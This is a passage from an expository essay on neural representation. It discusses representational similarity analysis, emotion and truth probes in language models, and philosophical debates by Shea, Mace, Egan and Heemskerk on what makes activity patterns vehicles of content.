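Rotating a set of activity patterns leaves the distances between them unchanged, so some researchers look for the stable part of a code in those distances. In the human visual cortex, the distances stayed the same while the responses drifted. The usual method is representational similarity analysis. Researchers present the same stimuli to two systems, measure the distance between the responses to every pair of stimuli in each system, and correlate the two lists of distances. They don't have to match individual neurons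 or units, so they can compare a monkey with a person, or either with an artificial network.

But two systems can have matching distances even if they respond to different properties, as Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, show. They imagine one system that responds only to how objects reflect light and another that responds only to their shape. Suppose a balloon scores 9 for shine and 10 for roundness, a light bulb 8 and 8, and a dog 1 and 2:

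| Pair | Difference in shine | Difference in roundness |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon and bulb | 1 | 2 |
| Balloon and dog | 8 | 8 |
| Bulb and dog | 7 | 6 |

The two lists have a correlation of 0.98, although neither system has information about the property the other uses. We can replace the balloon with a ball of chalk, which is just as round but scores 1 for shine, and the dog with a chrome statue of a dog, which scores 9 for shine. The differences in roundness stay the same, but those in shine become 7, 8 and 1, and the correlation falls to −0.06. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading match a "mimic effect" and the dependence on the choice of stimuli a "modulation effect".

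They produced both effects in real networks. They trained one network to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories, and another on the same photographs with one added pixel whose position gave away the category. The second network sorted pictures perfectly with the pixel but did little better than chance without it. On pictures with the pixel, its distances still matched those of the ordinary network about as well as two ordinary networks match each other. In another test, a network that relied on a small added patch matched recordings from monkeys' visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did.

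The researchers chose the positions of the pixels and patches to imitate the distances in the other system. With other positions, the match was much worse. The experiments therefore show that a misleading match is possible, but they don't measure how often one occurs. Dujmović and colleagues think such matches are plausible in ordinary collections of pictures, because categories that are alike in one way are often alike in others. Dogs and cats, for example, resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an aeroplane.

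Geometry can also stay the same within one network while the meaning changes. When polite reviews replaced positive ones at (2, 1), the two groups were still 4 apart. Stable distances are therefore good evidence that a code's structure has not changed, but someone still has to check the labels to see whether its meaning has.

That check is possible with emotions, because researchers can collect labelled examples in many settings. *Emotions Where Art Thou* reports that language models arrange emotions in a low-dimensional space, and that this arrangement is stable across layers. After alignment, the arrangement also fitted eight collections of real text in five languages, and linear probes performed well on them. As with the monkeys' reaching movements, the match depended partly on the alignment, so an unaligned probe might not transfer as well.

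### Stories as paths

A concept could also correspond to a path instead of a point. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, followed the emotions of short stories through the language model Llama 3.1 8B. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening and disgusting the story was so far. They also ran the stories through the model without questions and recorded the activation at the end of each sentence.

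They trained one linear probe per emotion on 2,500 stories to predict the model's ratings from its ninth-layer activations. On 500 new stories, the typical error was about 0.9 points out of 10. In one story, the hero falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped further down, and rescues them. The model's happiness ratings fell and its sadness ratings rose until the rescue, when both reversed. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, a shorter account of the same work, describes the activations as following "meandering paths" across a curved surface of emotions.

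The researchers made one map from the ratings and another from the activations, and found a correlation of 0.92 between the distances separating emotions on the two maps. But six emotions give only 15 distances, and the correlation was still 0.71 for six arbitrary concepts that the researchers did not expect to form a clear structure.

Steering gives better evidence that the model uses this arrangement. Adding the direction for sadness raised sadness ratings, but it also raised anger ratings and lowered happiness ratings. The distances between emotions on the map partly predicted these side effects, with a correlation of 0.65. In related work at Goodfire, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues point out that such a match is not guaranteed, since following a path through activation space could have produced unrelated changes in behaviour.

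The effect also depended on how the researchers obtained the steering direction. A direction found by subtracting averages worked at a single layer, but a probe's weights had an effect only when the researchers added them at seven layers at once, because later layers otherwise cancelled the change.

The results from Bigelow and colleagues are evidence for fixed directions, although the paper describes them in terms of trajectories. The same probe weights worked for the first sentence of a story and the last. If the direction for happiness had turned halfway through, one probe could not have predicted the ratings so well throughout. When a story turned sad, the activations moved within the same space.

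The stories were short and machine-written, and each rating applied to a whole story, not to a particular character. The probes also predicted the model's own ratings, so they would have reproduced any mistake the model made about a story.

### Does classifying paths remove the assumption?

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, make a stronger case for paths. They argue that probes which read one layer pick up superficial features of the wording, and that the way activations change between layers is a better sign of whether an answer is correct. For each token, they subtract the activation at each layer from the activation at the next:

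d = h(next layer) − h(this layer)

Suppose an activation goes from (0, 1) to (1, 1) to (2, 1). Both displacements are (1, 0). An activation that goes from (0, 5) to (1, 5) to (2, 5) has the same displacements, because subtraction removes the constant second number. If that number encodes something about the wording, the classifier can't rely on it. But what a layer adds can still depend on the wording, so subtraction solves only part of the problem.

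The researchers put the displacements for all tokens and layers into one long sequence. They then trained a small recurrent network on these sequences to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, without changing the language model. To test whether the method generalized, they trained the recurrent network on one collection of questions and applied it to eight others.

The table gives the average accuracy on the other collections for Llama 3.1 8B. The probe reads a single middle layer. "Raw path" means the recurrent network received the activations themselves, and "no order" means a different classifier received the displacements without their order.

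| Training questions | Linear probe | Displacements | Raw path | Displacements, no order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 70.5% | 79.3% | 83.6% | 73.2% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 71.0% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 72.8% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 65.1% | 76.8% | 69.9% | 72.7% |

Classifiers that read the whole path clearly carried over better than the probe. Displacements may not be the reason, because classifiers using raw activations did better when trained on ARC-Challenge and about equally well when trained on ARC-Easy. The order of the steps seems to help, but the classifier that ignored order also had a different design. Shuffling the steps and retraining the same recurrent network would be a cleaner test. Some of the recurrent network's advantage may also come from its size, since it has 4.76 million parameters and a linear probe on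 this model has about 4,000.

The path classifier's performance depended heavily on its training questions. After training on BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about short passages, it averaged only 53.0% on the other collections, compared with 50.6% for the probe. The classifier trained on ARC-Challenge even scored higher on BoolQ (96.9%) than the one trained on BoolQ itself (85.1%). If correct answers all produced the same kind of path, the choice of training questions should matter less.

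Reading paths still assumes a fixed correspondence, but for paths instead of points. The recurrent network's weights stay the same for every question, so a given sequence of displacements always gets the same score. If we rotate the film-review space by 90 degrees, the displacements (1, 0) and (1, 0) become (0, 1) and (0, 1). A classifier that adds up their first numbers gives 2 before the rotation and 0 afterwards, so it fails for the same reason as the old probe.

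Some measures of a path stay the same when the path is rotated. Damirchi and colleagues also tried measures such as speed, which is the length of each displacement, and curvature, which depends on the angle between successive displacements. In the example, the speed is 1 at each step before and after the rotation. A classifier based on speed would therefore not need directions to stay fixed, but it would work on new tasks only if the same speeds went with correct answers there.

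Speed was the most useful of these measures in Llama, but none of them consistently matched the accuracy of the model's own answers. They were even less consistent in a larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B. The researchers switched to a trained classifier because these measures discard information about direction. So in this experiment, the measures that depended least on how the network encodes information were also the least informative.

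### The job a pattern does

A more abstract option is to identify patterns by what they do. In Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*'s discussion of how to sort patterns into types, the starting point is a set of four requirements that the philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed in 2007 for artificial networks. A good way of typing vehicles should:

1. capture a property of the mechanism by which the network performs its task;
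2. ignore the details of particular weights and activations;
3. allow different networks trained on the same task to share the same types;
4. help explain why the network also gives correct answers on examples outside its training set.

Single units often fail these requirements. Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, gives the example of a network that classifies colours. Its input consists of 12 measurements of light, each written as eight binary digits, so it has 96 input units, one for each digit. If a measurement is 11010011, or 211 in decimal, only the eight digits together represent anything about the colour.

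Shea suggests that in many networks the vehicles are clusters of activations, or attractors. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, had no relevant clusters before training. Afterwards, the activations in its middle layer fell into separate regions for vowels and consonants, although its designers had trained it only to produce the right sounds. The attractors that Freeman and Skarda refused to call representations could therefore be vehicles on Shea's account.

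The film-review networks meet all four requirements if we treat their clusters as the vehicles. One network puts positive reviews at the right of its space and another puts them at the top, but each has a cluster that causes its later layers to output a recommendation for the film. This description fits both networks because it doesn't mention where the cluster is. It also explains the networks' success on new reviews, which they classify correctly when the reviews land in the appropriate cluster.

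This preserves the correspondence, but it could make the claim as empty as one that allows unlimited mappings. If we define the vehicle as whatever cluster leads to a recommendation, it will lead to one by definition, however much the activations change. Shea's last requirement keeps the claim from being empty, because a cluster has to account for new examples as well as those used to find it. But a functional description doesn't specify where the cluster is, so researchers still have to locate it in each network, and again if it moves.

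### What makes two patterns the same?

All of these replies assume that we can recognise a pattern when it returns in another form. Mace doubts that neuroscientists have a principled way to do this. The target is vehicle realism, the view that the patterns which carry content are real features of the brain, even if their content depends partly on how scientists interpret them. The argument goes roughly as follows:

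1. A good reason to think that a pattern is real, and not an error or a product of one instrument, is that scientists find it again at other times, in other brains and with other tools.
2. To find it again, they have to judge that two patterns are the same in the ways that matter.
3. No accepted theory specifies those ways. They could include which neurons are active, how the neurons are connected, how often they fire or exactly when.
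4. Scientists therefore make patterns comparable by coarse-graining, which means leaving out detail. For example, they average over electrodes or smooth out the timing of a neuron's pulses.
5. Coarse-graining may leave out details that the brain uses, or group together patterns that the brain treats differently. Finding the same coarse-grained pattern twice therefore doesn't show that the pattern is a real vehicle.

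Mace thinks scientists can keep coarse-graining, because they can still learn a lot about how the brain works from a coarse pattern. But Mace objects to philosophers who treat that success as proof that the pattern exists in the brain in that form.

The rotated film-review code shows how hard it is to choose the right amount of detail. If whole activations have to match, then (2, 1) and (−1, 2) are different patterns, and the correspondence fails. We could instead count two patterns as the same whenever a rotation turns one into the other. That makes (2, 1) and (−1, 2) the same, as we wanted, but it also makes (2, 1) and (−2, 1) the same, because all three points are equally far from the origin. This rule erases the difference between positive and negative. To keep that difference, we have to apply one rotation to all the activations together and compare the whole arrangement.

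Mace argues in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that a second problem remains even after coarse-graining. Neuroscientists disagree about whether memories reside in molecules, in the connections between neurons, or in groups of neurons. Identifying a memory by the percentage of active neurons in a region gives a pattern that is easy to find again, but doesn't rule out that the molecules or connections are the real vehicle. It is hard to decide between these candidates experimentally because intervening on one usually changes the others. Mace therefore favours a pragmatic view, on which scientists choose vehicles partly to suit their purposes.

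A realist can answer that the system itself determines whether two patterns are the same. They are the same if whatever uses them responds to both in the same way. For example, a layer that uses only the first number responds in the same way to (2, 1) and (2, 50). After the 90-degree turn, the adjusted layer responds to (−1, 2) as it used to respond to (2, 1), so these patterns also play the same role.

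Mace agrees that function helps identify vehicles but thinks current tools are too crude to find their exact boundaries in the brain. In an artificial network, researchers can change one number, keep the others fixed, and run the later layers again. The realist's answer is therefore stronger for language models than for brains. But on that answer, whether two patterns count as the same still depends on the readout. Another part of the network might use the second number, and for that part (2, 1) and (2, 50) would be different patterns.

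### Content as a gloss

Egan is a realist about vehicles but not about content. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan aims to keep representations in neuroscience without requiring a special relation between a brain state and what it stands for. In the *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan says the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. The scientific theory describes what a mechanism computes, how it does so, and how its states correlate with things in the environment. Content is a "gloss", an informal description that connects the theory to whatever people wanted explained.

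Egan's example is a state in a frog that correlates with flies, food, and small dark moving things. A scientist who studies the frog's place in its environment might say the state means "fly". Someone interested in the frog's survival might choose "food", and someone interested in how the mechanism works might choose "small dark moving thing". If the frog snaps at a moving pellet, it has made a mistake under the first two descriptions but not the last. On Egan's view, a state is accurate or inaccurate only relative to one of these descriptions, or glosses.

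If Egan is right, once we know what a direction in a network correlates with and what it does, there is no further fact about which concept it *really* stands for. But some labels can still suit a given purpose better than others. "True" and "true according to the current role" fit a direction equally well in ordinary conversations, but they predict different scores when a model plays a mystic. That difference matters to someone who wants to detect false statements, and choosing the more convenient label doesn't remove it.

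Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that scientists can't find vehicles without first assuming a content. Scientists look for activity that correlates with something they take it to represent, such as a feature of a stimulus, and then revise their ideas about the activity and its content together. Content is therefore too central to their research to be a mere gloss. Mace and Roskies expect Egan's position to turn into either realism about content or pragmatism about both content and vehicles.

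Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that the feature of the stimulus is an objective part of the theory and helps determine the content, but is not itself the content and does not completely settle it. A provisional label can also help scientists find a structure without being essential to it. For example, they might start by assuming that some cells represent edges, discover exactly what makes the cells respond, and then change the label.

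Both sides describe something that happens in probing. The labelled examples determine which direction a researcher finds, but the direction's effect on the network doesn't depend on its name. Steering with a direction labelled "truth" would have the same result if the researcher had called it "confidence". This supports Egan's distinction between finding a vehicle and saying what makes it one.

Heemskerk defends realism about content with a 2017 experiment by Chang and Tsao on monkey neurons that respond to faces. Chang and Tsao described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. Each cell's response was close to a weighted sum of these numbers, much like a linear probe's score. Shape had the most weight in some cells, and appearance in others. Heemskerk argues that since both kinds of cell perform the same type of calculation, scientists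 can tell them apart only by what they represent.

Egan could answer that the two kinds of cell have different weights. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle explains why the weights differ, and that we have to mention shape and appearance to make sense of them. This shows that the explanation must refer to the world outside the brain. But Egan's theory already includes correlations with the environment, so it is less clear that the explanation also needs content.

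Heemskerk therefore adds the condition that a state represents only what later parts of the system can decode from it. If a cell's activity also correlated with something that no later region could decode, a change in that correlation would make no difference to the animal. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces accurately from the activity of about 200 cells and proposed that the brain decodes them in a similar way. Heemskerk accepts that this proposal still needs testing, because the reconstruction shows only what the experimenters could decode.
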